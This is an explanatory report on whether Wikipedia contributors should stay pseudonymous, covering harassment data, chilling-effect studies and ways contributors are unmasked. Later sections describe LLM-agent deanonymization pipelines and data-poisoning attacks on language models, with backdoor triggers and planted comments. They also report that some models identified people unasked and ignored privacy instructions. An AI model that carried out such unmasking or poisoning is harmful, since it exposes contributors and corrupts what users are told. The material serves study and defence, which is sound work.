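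In a 2017 study of English Wikipedia's talk pages, Wulczyn and his colleagues found that a comment from an unregistered visitor was about six times as likely to be an attack as one from a registered user. This supports the view that people behave worse when they have no reputation to lose. But unregistered visitors wrote fewer than half of the attacks, and about 30% came from registered users with more than 100 edits, who had a history on the site and something to lose. The study compared only registered and unregistered users, and most people in both groups don't give their legal names, so it cannot show how a legal-name rule would affect attacks.

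*A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined edits made through Tor, an anonymity tool that Wikipedia normally blocks because vandals use it. It found that many of these edits fit the site's norms, but some put the community at risk.

Identifying every contributor would help victims pursue their attackers, but it would also give attackers their victims' names. The two groups worked on the same articles, according to Forte and colleagues' interviews. Wikipedia tries to separate them by making doxxing an offense for which editors can lose their accounts, but this works only against people who still want an account.

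### The Wikimedia Foundation's safety measures

The Foundation's most basic protection for editors is to keep little data about them. In meetings in January 2025, 404 Media reported, its lawyers told editors that it deletes or anonymizes the IP addresses connected with edits after 90 days. In the first half of 2024 it received 26 formal requests for user information, six of them from the United States, and provided some information in two cases. Keeping so little data works well against a lawsuit or a subpoena, but it also means that the Foundation often cannot tell a victim who is behind a threat.

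Other measures, such as temporary accounts for logged-out visitors, limit what the public can see about editors. Some language editions let editors register a second account with the administrators and use it only for controversial subjects, which keeps that work separate from the rest of their lives. Editors who need Tor can request an exemption from the block on it, but they must explain the danger they face. Several of the Tor users Forte and colleagues interviewed did not know exemptions existed, and two had stopped editing because of the block.

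For editors who have already been identified, the Foundation runs a legal defense program that can pay for their lawyers if they were contributing in good faith. The Foundation has recently fought cases in Germany and India, where a court has pressed it to identify editors. It also has a human rights team, which has worked mainly with volunteers in repressive countries. One of the Foundation's lawyers suggested in the January meetings that the team might need to do more elsewhere. When an editor asked about moving the headquarters out of the United States, another lawyer said that a move could cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and would achieve little, because much American law would still apply.

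Volunteers handle most harassment between editors on Wikimedia projects. In 2024 they gained a global committee to oversee the Universal Code of Conduct, which sets rules on behavior for every project. The Wikimedia Foundation has also been building an Incident Reporting System to give people a clearer way to ask for help. According to Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025), its staff mapped volunteer-created help pages and noticeboards in the second half of 2025 to inform the system's design. Before launching the system, the Foundation planned to ask editors, "do you know how to get help if you are harassed on this project?"

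## How anonymity affects what gets written

Safety is reason enough to protect contributors, whatever it does to the encyclopedia. Defenders of pseudonyms often go further and claim that protection also improves the knowledge that readers and AI models receive. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some subjects are risky to write about.
2. People at risk stop writing, or write less, when others can name them.
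3. Those people know things that other contributors don't.
4. So naming contributors narrows and skews the written record, and models learn from what is left.

The Belarusian court cases show that some subjects are risky to write about, at least in some countries. The other steps are harder to support.

### Do people write less when others can name them?

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect on Wikipedia dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney's *Chilling Effects* compared traffic to privacy-sensitive articles before and after the news and found an immediate, statistically significant drop. Common Dreams (2016) reported a 20% fall in views of articles on terrorism. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary of the same study, gives nearly 30% and reports a larger drop for the topics that survey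 respondents considered most private.

Penney counted page views, so the study is about reading. Editors might be more cautious than readers because edits, unlike page views, leave a permanent public record. But editors are also more committed to the site, and nobody can tell from page views which matters more.

From July 2007, South Korea required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify users' real names before letting them post. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, traces the law to worries about libel and to several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. Sites could still display pseudonyms, so the law let the authorities trace people without exposing them to other users.

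Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* compares posts from before and after the law on two political forums, one that displayed pseudonyms and one that already displayed real names. It uses the same months of 2006 as a control. On the pseudonymous forum, swearing and slander became less common, mainly among frequent posters. The law had no measurable effect on how many people took part, which is the most direct evidence against the claim that people write less when they can be traced.

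Cho and Kim's study of South Korea's identity-verification law is weaker evidence than it looks. Most large Korean sites had already verified identities at sign-up, and existing members did not have to do anything new, so the law may have changed little for them. Cho and Kim's list of slanderous expressions also included a vulgar nickname for the president, so some of the drop in slander that they count as an improvement could be the suppression of political criticism that the law's critics feared.

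In August 2012, all eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court sided with the critics, ruling that the law discouraged people from voicing dissent because they feared punishment. This was a legal judgment rather than a measurement of the law's effect. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the court also rejected a separate rule requiring news sites to verify the names of people who posted about parties and candidates.

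The benefits of the law are uncertain too. Poynter (2012) reported the Korean communications regulator's finding that the law had cut malicious comments by only 0.9%. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when some sites had stopped verifying names. They found that compulsory verification increased abuse, but that abuse was less common among people who chose to comment through their social media accounts. Both of the study's findings need some caution, because sites chose whether to keep verifying and users chose whether to link their accounts.

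A milder measure can also reduce participation. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, found that after a website made each user's past comments public, malicious comments fell, but so did comments in general. The effect was stronger among older women. Wikipedia has always published its editors' histories, so people deterred by this probably never became editors.

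### What wikis lose when they require accounts

The best causal evidence on identity rules comes from wikis other than Wikipedia. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis on subjects such as television shows and video games, all hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Each wiki had at some point stopped accepting edits from people who were not logged in, so contributors had to create an account but did not have to reveal who they were.

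Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself in the eight weeks before and after the change. Their model accounted for growth or decline already under way, to isolate any sudden shift at the changeover. In a typical wiki, the number of edits that were later reverted fell from 44 to 10 a week. But edits that nobody reverted also fell, from 617 to 409, so the wiki lost about six acceptable edits for every bad one it avoided. A stricter measure, which counts how much of the added text survives later revisions, fell by 44%.

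Unreverted edits by people who already had accounts also fell, by about 37%, although the rule required nothing new of them. Hill and Shaw think that even poor edits by unregistered visitors prompt regular editors to correct and expand articles, but they could not test this directly.

The wikis' administrators chose to require accounts, so these wikis may have differed from others. Results also varied, with unreverted edits rising in 50 of the 136 wikis. Still, Hill and Shaw cite an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study in which asking unregistered editors to sign up cut overall productivity by 25–30%, which suggests the effect is not limited to fan sites.

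Inconvenience caused these losses. A legal-name rule would add fear and would presumably cause larger losses. But Hill and Shaw had no information about the people who left, and they may simply have been fans unwilling to fill in a form.

### What Tor users write

People who use Tor have at least taken trouble to hide. Wikipedia tried to block them, but Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, found 11,363 edits that got through to English Wikipedia between 2007 and 2018. They identified these by matching the IP addresses of logged-out editors against archived lists of Tor's exit nodes, the relays whose addresses are shown to websites in place of the user's own.

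They then sampled equal numbers of edits made in the same months by three other groups: logged-out visitors who did not use Tor, people making their first edit with an account, and account holders who had edited before.

| Measure | Tor users | Other logged-out visitors | First-time account holders | Established account holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article edits that others reverted, to 2013 | 41.1% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
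| Attempts to undo others' edits that stood | 29.4% | 70.8% | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| All other edits that stood | 63.8% | 70.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| Sampled edits that raters judged not damaging | 70.1% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 92.7% |

Raters who saw only the change itself, not who had made it, judged Tor users' contributions to be about as good as those of other newcomers and much worse than those of established editors. On a measure of how much added text survives the next seven revisions, Tor users averaged 547, against 282 for other logged-out visitors and 456 for first-time account holders, although a few exceptional contributions raised the Tor average.

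The clearest difference was that Tor users often tried to undo other people's edits, and usually failed. Tran and colleagues found 30 cases in which a Tor user broke Wikipedia's rule against reverting a page more than three times in 24 hours, compared with 13 in the three other groups combined. Prejudice may explain some of the reverted Tor edits, but not the whole gap. Of the 2,124 cases in which editors gave a reason, only 162 (less than 8%) were related to the use of Tor, such as a complaint about proxies.

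The topics Tor users edited bear more directly on whether they know different things. Tran and colleagues used software to sort the edited articles into 20 topics by their vocabulary. Tor users were more likely than the other editors to edit articles on politics, technology and religion, and less likely to edit those on sports. This fits the idea that anonymity helps people write about sensitive subjects, but it does not show that Tor users added facts nobody else would have. Nor does it show that they were in danger, since someone evading a ban to pursue a grudge might also edit articles on politics.

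Tran and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the sample. Most people who meet the block probably give up, so those who got through may be unusually casual, determined or angry. The sample is also very small. All the Tor edits in the study amount to less than two hours of normal activity on English Wikipedia, which was receiving 1.8 edits a second in early 2019. No one knows how much Tor users would write if Wikipedia didn't block them.

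### Accountability and true belief

The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold argues that naming people can make a community know less. In *Trustworthiness and Truth*, she uses "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens, to mean holding the real person responsible for what an online identity does. Her argument therefore doesn't cover blocking Marshwren's account, though she suspects that such blocking has some of the same problems.

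Frost-Arnold judges a system by whether it leads people to true beliefs. Some philosophers care most about gaining truths and others about avoiding errors, and the two aims can conflict, since a strict filter may keep out falsehoods but leave people ignorant. She argues that both groups have reason to worry about requiring real names, even though the requirement might seem to suit those who most want to avoid errors.

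If contributors must use their real names, those with the most to lose will keep quiet. Examples include citizen journalists covering Mexican drug cartels and Egyptian women who report street harassment to HarassMap, a website that plots incidents on a map. The community then misses truths they could have shared. Errors also go uncorrected, because people outside the mainstream are often the ones who notice a biased assumption. When they do speak, prejudiced readers may dismiss them because of their names.

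Investigating only suspicious contributors has a different drawback, which is that people who want to stay hidden learn to avoid saying anything surprising, even though surprising truths are especially valuable. Frost-Arnold's main case is *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a 2011 blog supposedly by a Syrian lesbian named Amina. After a post reported Amina's kidnapping, bloggers and journalists established that the author was Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh. The investigation exposed a damaging lie, but some investigators had doubted Amina partly because they thought no openly lesbian woman could live in Damascus. The gay Syrian blogger who first raised the alarm also became more guarded online once the story drew attention to people like him.

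Frost-Arnold accepts that anonymity also helps liars and vandals, and cites a Wikipedia study in which unregistered users made 97% of the vandalizing edits. She also concedes that anonymity may bring no net gain if harassers drive away the same people it protects, so her argument depends on effective moderation. She does not claim to have measured whether the truths gained outnumber the falsehoods. Hill and Shaw's results support her in that an identity rule prevented more good edits than bad ones on the wikis they studied, but they do not show that the rule reduced diversity.

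### Why an unnamed author may deserve less belief

Goldberg (2013) argues in *Anonymous Assertions* that when people state something as fact, listeners are entitled to expect them to have the knowledge or evidence to back it up. Someone who can't provide it may lose trust, friends or a job. Knowing this, speakers take more care, and listeners have a reason to believe them.

Anonymity removes most of that pressure, and both speaker and listener know it. Listeners can normally consider who is speaking, how the person says it, the setting, and whether the claim is plausible, but with an anonymous statement they often have only plausibility. Goldberg asks readers to imagine finding a coherent web page about a place they know nothing about. They would probably not notice if the author had made it all up. He concludes that two equally informed people could hear the same claim, one from a known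 speaker and one anonymously, and only the first would be justified in believing it.

Frost-Arnold and Goldberg can both be right, because she writes about which truths people dare to publish and he is concerned with how far a reader should believe any one claim. A society could gain knowledge from anonymous contributors and still have good reason to check each of their claims more carefully. *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* departs further from Goldberg, arguing that the standards for known speakers should not apply to anonymous ones.

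Pseudonyms weaken Goldberg's argument. He counts an author as anonymous if readers cannot work out who is behind the pseudonym, but much of what he values in a known speaker is an identity that others can follow over time and hold responsible. Marshwren has such an identity among fellow editors, though readers who never open the page history get little direct benefit from it.

### Trusting the source instead of the author

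Wikipedians' simpler answer to Goldberg is that readers don't need to trust Marshwren, because the sentence about the bridge cites a newspaper, where anyone can check the date. Goldberg allows that a site on the "Wikipedia model", where anyone can easily correct anyone else, might make anonymous statements worth believing if enough people keep watch.

Citing sources works well for a single fact but less well for an article's balance, since every sentence can have a good source while the author leaves out the facts on the other side. Even for single facts, somebody has to check the source, and a local newspaper from 1954 may be hard to find.

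Wikipedia's reliance on sources also weakens the claim that contributors at risk bring unique knowledge. Wikipedia does not accept an editor's personal testimony, so a witness to a massacre can't simply describe it there. Such a person can still find and read sources that others would miss, and criticize articles that get the subject wrong. That is valuable, but in principle someone in a safer place with the same language skills could do it.

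### From wikis to models

Penney's and Tran's findings come from Wikipedia, Hill and Shaw's from Wikia's wikis, and the Korean findings from political forums and news comments. None of these researchers examined training data or tested a language model, so the last step of the argument, that models learn from a narrower record, is an inference.

Since developers usually train on the current text of each article, the most relevant results concern text that survives. If an identity rule reduced surviving text on Wikipedia by close to the 44% that Hill and Shaw measured, new articles and updates would reach training sets more slowly. Text that editors had already written would remain, so a model's knowledge of recent events and neglected subjects would be affected most.

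A model may also learn the same fact from another source. If Marshwren never writes about the bridge, the newspaper report may still be in a web archive. The loss is greatest where Wikipedia would be the only accessible account, perhaps because the sources are on paper or in a language with little text online.

Citations protect a model less than a reader because data cleaning usually removes footnotes along with other formatting. The model is then trained on the claim without its source, and a chatbot may repeat it without one. Forum posts often cite no source in the first place, so the case for believing an unnamed contributor rests on other users' votes and corrections, which developers may or may not keep.

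## How pseudonymous contributors are identified

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to a legal name or to another account of the same person. The Heritage Foundation proposed several ways to deanonymize Wikipedia editors in its slides, and researchers have tested most of them. An investigator can follow technical traces such as IP addresses, match overlapping records, compare writing styles, or have a language model piece together what someone has revealed over the years. Language models have also made some of the older methods cheaper and more accurate.

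### Technical traces

An internet provider can usually tell which customer had a given IP address at a given time, but it rarely discloses this without a legal demand. IP addresses are therefore most useful to police, courts and governments. Wikipedia no longer publishes them with new edits, though editors with CheckUser access can see the addresses that accounts use. Tor can hide a contributor's address from the site, but Wikipedia normally blocks editing through Tor.

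Websites sometimes leak users' IP addresses by accident. Economics Job Market Rumors, a forum where economists gossip anonymously, automatically generated usernames for its posters. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes how another team exploited a weakness in how the site generated these names and recovered the IP addresses behind 66% of posts.

### Matching overlapping records

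People in a set of records can still be identified after their names are removed if the same facts appear elsewhere with names attached. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and gender together can single out 87% of Americans.

The best-known demonstration used film ratings that Netflix had published, without customers' names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some customers' records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They scored each profile by how closely its ratings and dates agreed with the anonymous record, and accepted the best match only if its score was high enough.

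Lermen and colleagues built a version of the method that gives more weight to films with fewer ratings. Each film's weight is 1/log(1 + c), where c is the number of people who have rated it, so a film with 10 ratings counts nearly four times as much as one with 10,000.

Like a list of film ratings, a Wikipedia editing history can help identify someone because few people share the same combination of entries. Thousands of people have edited the article on the Second World War, but perhaps only a dozen have edited both the article on Marshwren's town and one on an obscure species of moth. If someone posts about the same two subjects in the same months on a local history site, under a real name, that person is an obvious candidate for being Marshwren.

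Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix exercise with AI agents. When the attacker knew very little about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to.

### Writing style

Stylometry measures writing habits, such as sentence length, punctuation, and the frequency of common words like "the" and "of". Software compares an anonymous text's measurements with those of texts by known authors.

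Software that identifies who wrote a text works best when there are few candidates. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained software on about 5,000 words by each of several Reddit users, then used it to identify who had written other comments of at least 128 words each. It was right about 80–89% of the time with four candidates, depending on the group of users, and 67–76% of the time with sixteen. Random guessing would have been right 25% and 6% of the time, respectively.

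Someone who wants to unmask a Wikipedia editor usually has no list of candidates, and drawing one up is difficult. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave an AI agent news articles without bylines and had it find 20 candidates for each. The list included the real author only 1.2% of the time. When the researchers first built a database of journalists and samples of their work, this rose to 78.1%. Their agent ran on a model from April 2025, so a newer one might do better without the database. But the agent's success clearly depended mostly on this preparation, which is easier for journalists, who sign their work, than for people who have never published under their own names.

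Wikipedia articles are poor material for stylometry because the house style is neutral and several people may have rewritten the same sentence. Talk-page comments are better, since each has one author and a signature. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding accounts that one person secretly runs. Such a match shows that two accounts belong to the same person, but not who that person is.

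### Language models that combine clues

Most of what people reveal online is in ordinary prose, which older matching programs could not use. A human investigator could use it to identify someone, but this took hours and was rarely worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues showed in February 2026 that language models can do the same work for a few dollars.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts. The researchers removed names, personal links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, so its recall, the share of identifiable people it correctly identified, was 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision, the share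 of its identifications that were right, was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to process.

Each clue, such as Marshwren's town or the school where Marshwren taught, narrows the set of people who could have written the posts, so no single clue has to identify the writer.

The results varied with what people had talked about. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent identified 13, with 72% precision. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on software careers, it identified only 9, with 90% precision, probably because many of them had discussed their work in general terms. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. They judged that it had identified 9 of the 33 scientists tested and wrongly named 2, but the dataset has no answer key, so these figures are uncertain.

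#### A method for thousands of accounts

An agent that searches the web makes it hard to tell which part of the process is doing the work. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system, which looks for matches between two fixed sets of profiles. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each person's posts and lists the facts that might help to identify them.
2. **Search.** The system converts each list into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
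3. **Reason.** A language model compares the likeliest candidates with the target and picks one, or none. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match. The attacker sets a minimum score, and a higher minimum gives fewer identifications but a larger share of right ones.

The researchers tested the system on three tasks. They matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, Reddit users' comments in a general film community to their comments in specialized ones, and Reddit users' older comments to those they wrote at least a year later. They also adapted the Netflix method to each task for comparison.

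| Matching task | Candidates | Netflix method, recall at 99% precision | New system, recall at 99% precision | New system, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Two sets of Reddit film communities | 9,781 | About 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit comments a year apart | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Most of the improvement in the LinkedIn test came from the Reason stage. Search alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision. The system's recall fell fairly slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it went from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers estimate about 45% with a million, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

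People who had posted more were much easier to identify. In the film test, where the system could use only opinions about films, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. If the same pattern held on Wikipedia, the most prolific editors, whom critics most want to identify, would be at the greatest risk.

The test with comments a year apart suggests that an editor's new account may be easy to connect to the old one if the editor keeps the same interests and talks about the same life.

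#### How far the results apply to volunteers

These recall figures are probably too high for people who try to hide. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they may not have been careful about what they revealed. In the Reddit tests, both halves of each pair came from a single account, but people might behave differently on a secret second account. The test with comments a year apart also included only people who had written at least 200 comments over at least three years. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases, and they can't rule out that the models remembered some of the posts from training.

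Nobody appears to have published a test of how often such methods can find the legal names of Wikipedia editors. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of authorship attribution, cites a Wikipedia dataset with suitable material, the Million Authors Corpus, but that dataset is for deciding whether two texts have the same author.

Encyclopedia editors could be easier to identify than forum users, because their complete histories are public and carry exact times, which gives an attacker a lot to match. Or they could be harder to identify, because articles leave little room for opinions or anecdotes, and an editor who avoids chatting on talk pages may reveal few personal facts.

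### Naming an author from a single text

Lermen and colleagues' system needs a profile built from many posts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it.

The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Its accuracy was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers but 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions.

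Identification depends most on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it had said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it had said it did not know at all. The journalist Kelsey Piper found something similar in April 2026. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft but could not name friends who had published little under their own names. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a Semafor writer repeated the experiment with part of his own book and was also identified.

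Wikipedia's page histories already show editors' usernames, so recovering a username reveals little. The danger is that a model might link Marshwren's talk-page comments to a blog or academic paper that the same person signed with their legal name. This method is much less likely to identify someone who has never published under their legal name.

### How often a named person is the right one

A precision of 90% in an experiment does not mean that nine in ten identifications will be right in real life. In Lermen and colleagues' main tests, every target had a match among the candidates. A real attacker might search LinkedIn for people who have no LinkedIn profile, and any name the system then gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues provide a formula for this:

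Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1−π)·FPIR)

- **π** is the share of targets who can be found at all, because they have a match among the candidates.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of findable targets whom the system names correctly. It is the same as recall.
- **FMR**, the false match rate, is the share of findable targets for whom the system names someone else.
- **FPIR**, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unfindable targets for whom the system names anyone.

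The top of the fraction counts correct identifications, and the bottom counts all identifications, right and wrong.

Suppose an attacker uses a system on 10,000 Wikipedia editors, of whom 100 are findable. The system has a TPR of 0.5, and its FMR and FPIR are both 0.05. It correctly names 50 of the findable editors and misidentifies 5. It also names 5% of the 9,900 unfindable editors, which adds 495 wrong identifications. Only 50 of its 550 identifications, or about 9%, are right.

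| Findable editors (π) | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 9% |

The number of wrong names stays at 500 because the two error rates are equal, while the number of right names falls. The attacker sees the same kind of output in every row and has no direct way to learn which row applies.

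An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that one version of their system could still find about 9% of findable people at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 was findable. That precision would require the system to name someone for only about one unfindable target in a million, but the researchers tested it on 5,000 such targets. The estimate depends on the system having made no such mistakes in that sample, which is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

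These tools are most dangerous to a contributor when the attacker already has good reason to think the contributor is on a particular list, such as a company's staff directory. If the attacker runs the same tool on everyone who has edited a controversial article, most of the resulting accusations could be false.

### People wrongly identified

When a model misidentifies the person behind a pseudonymous text, it often names another real person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 combinations of models and settings on 822 invented interviews, which were based on facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model settled on another answer, it named a specific person unrelated to the interview in 81.6% of cases.

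The errors also follow a pattern. Wyss and Overdorf removed the true author from the list of suspects, which forced their software to name someone else. It tended to choose people who shared the author's gender, native language or age group. If the real Marshwren is a non-native speaker of English, suspicion may fall on another non-native speaker, who may already be an easy target. Piper saw a similar effect among her friends. When the model failed to identify one friend from messages in a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper herself. It attributed another friend's writing to yet another friend.

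A model's stated confidence is a useful warning, but its reliability depends on the model. Desai and colleagues found that when Fable 5.2 reported confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download. The reasons a model gives are less useful. Piper found that they were often nonsense even when the name was right, but a hostile reader may still take a fluent explanation as evidence.

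Someone mistaken for the pseudonymous contributor Marshwren has almost no way to disprove it. The Wikimedia Foundation usually has no legal name on file to check. Only the real Marshwren could settle the matter, and would have to reveal their own identity to do so.

### Defenses and their limits

Wen and Li also measured how well changing a text hides its author. They took 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, altered them in several ways, and tried 12 combinations of models and settings on each version.

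| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names and other obvious identifiers | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as revealing | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names, the standard way to anonymize a document, had little effect. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews, because an ordinary description of a job, a project and a period of time can be as revealing as a name. Paraphrasing doesn't remove those details.

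False details worked best, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A Wikipedia editor could invent a hometown on a user page, but not in an article. Other people might also trust the editor less if they discovered the lie.

The most dependable defense is to reveal less, but this only helps with future posts. Wikipedia keeps old revisions and publishes them in bulk, so an editor can't take back fifteen years of talk-page comments. Desai and colleagues note that deleting a text from the web does not remove it from models already trained on it.

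Websites could limit bulk downloads and detect scraping, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. Wikipedia deliberately gives away its full history, so it would have to abandon one of its principles to do this.

AI companies could make their models refuse to identify people. When Wen and Li told the models to protect the interviewee's privacy, the average success rate fell to 21.6%, the lowest in their tests. But an attacker would not give that instruction, and some models ignored it. Among the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person in enough detail to help someone else search. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably block these attacks, because each step looks like an innocent request to summarize or rank something. Two of the five most successful configurations in Wen and Li's tests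 used models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

### Disguising one's style with AI

Contributors can try to evade stylometry by having a language model paraphrase their writing, but Desai and colleagues found that this gives only partial protection, because the content of a text can still point to its author. *I Am No One* (2026) proposes having a model first describe a writer's habits of sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, so that the paraphrase can avoid them. Zhang and Zhang's agent similarly identifies which features gave an author away and uses them to guide a rewrite.

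English Wikipedia has largely ruled this defense out for articles, because its March 2026 ban on AI text also forbids using a model to rewrite them. Its guideline on writing articles with large language models still lets editors use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided that they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a narrower version that allows only "basic copyedits". A rewrite thorough enough to hide an editor's style would break the rule.

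Such a rewrite might also attract attention. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 recognized AI prose in 81% of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the words. An editor who used AI to avoid being identified could end up in a dispute about AI use instead. The guideline offers some protection, because it warns that some people naturally write like chatbots and that style alone is not enough to justify sanctions.

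Marshwren can still legitimately ask a model what is distinctive about a draft and then change those features by hand, as Zhang and Zhang suggest for writers who can't use AI-generated text. This is slow, and an editor who makes fifty small changes a day is unlikely to keep it up. It also doesn't hide the bridge, the school and the moths, which an attacker can find from the list of articles Marshwren has edited, without reading the prose.

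## The case for tracing who shapes a model's training data

Language models can now unmask some contributors for a few dollars, so it matters whether anyone has a good reason to do it. The best reason is accountability. What contributors write changes what AI models tell a very large audience, and people with that much influence should have to answer for it. Only a known person can properly do so, because someone who loses a pseudonym can create another in a minute. On this argument, contributors, or at least the most influential ones, should be identifiable.

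Chatbots strengthen this argument. A Wikipedia reader who doubts Marshwren's sentence about the bridge can find Marshwren in the page history and ask about it. Someone who gets the same claim from a chatbot may not know that it came from Wikipedia or whom to ask. If Wikipedia later blocks a group of editors for slanting an article, models already trained on the slanted text keep whatever they learned from it.

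### Can a few contributors change what a model says?

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. It can plant a trigger, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, or shift a belief, which changes what the model says about a subject to anyone who asks. The evidence for triggers is much stronger, and some people cite it as if it were evidence that poisoning can shift beliefs.

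Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest experiments on triggers, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Into the training data they mixed a few documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Models of every size learned the trigger from 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

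Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the attack. The attack used only 250 documents, totaling 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, an amount of text one person could produce.

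Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Changing a model's beliefs is harder than teaching it to respond to a made-up trigger phrase, probably because the phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts it. A claim about a famous company has to outweigh everything else in the data about that company.

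Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. They added text favoring one side to the training data, then measured how often the model rated a statement praising that side as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. They repeated the measurement after instruction tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from examples of helpful answers. These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

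| Planted share of the training text | Raw model prefers the promoted side | Same model after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' study. It moved the raw model's preference by 11 points and the tuned model's by about 2. In the smallest models, more of the effect remained after tuning.

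Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in comments that anyone could leave on public web pages, without posting on live sites. They estimated that if someone commented on every page that allowed it, about 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl would carry the comments into training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training set they examined. Many comment forms do not require an account, so naming every Wikipedia editor would leave this route open.

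#### False facts and true ones with a slant

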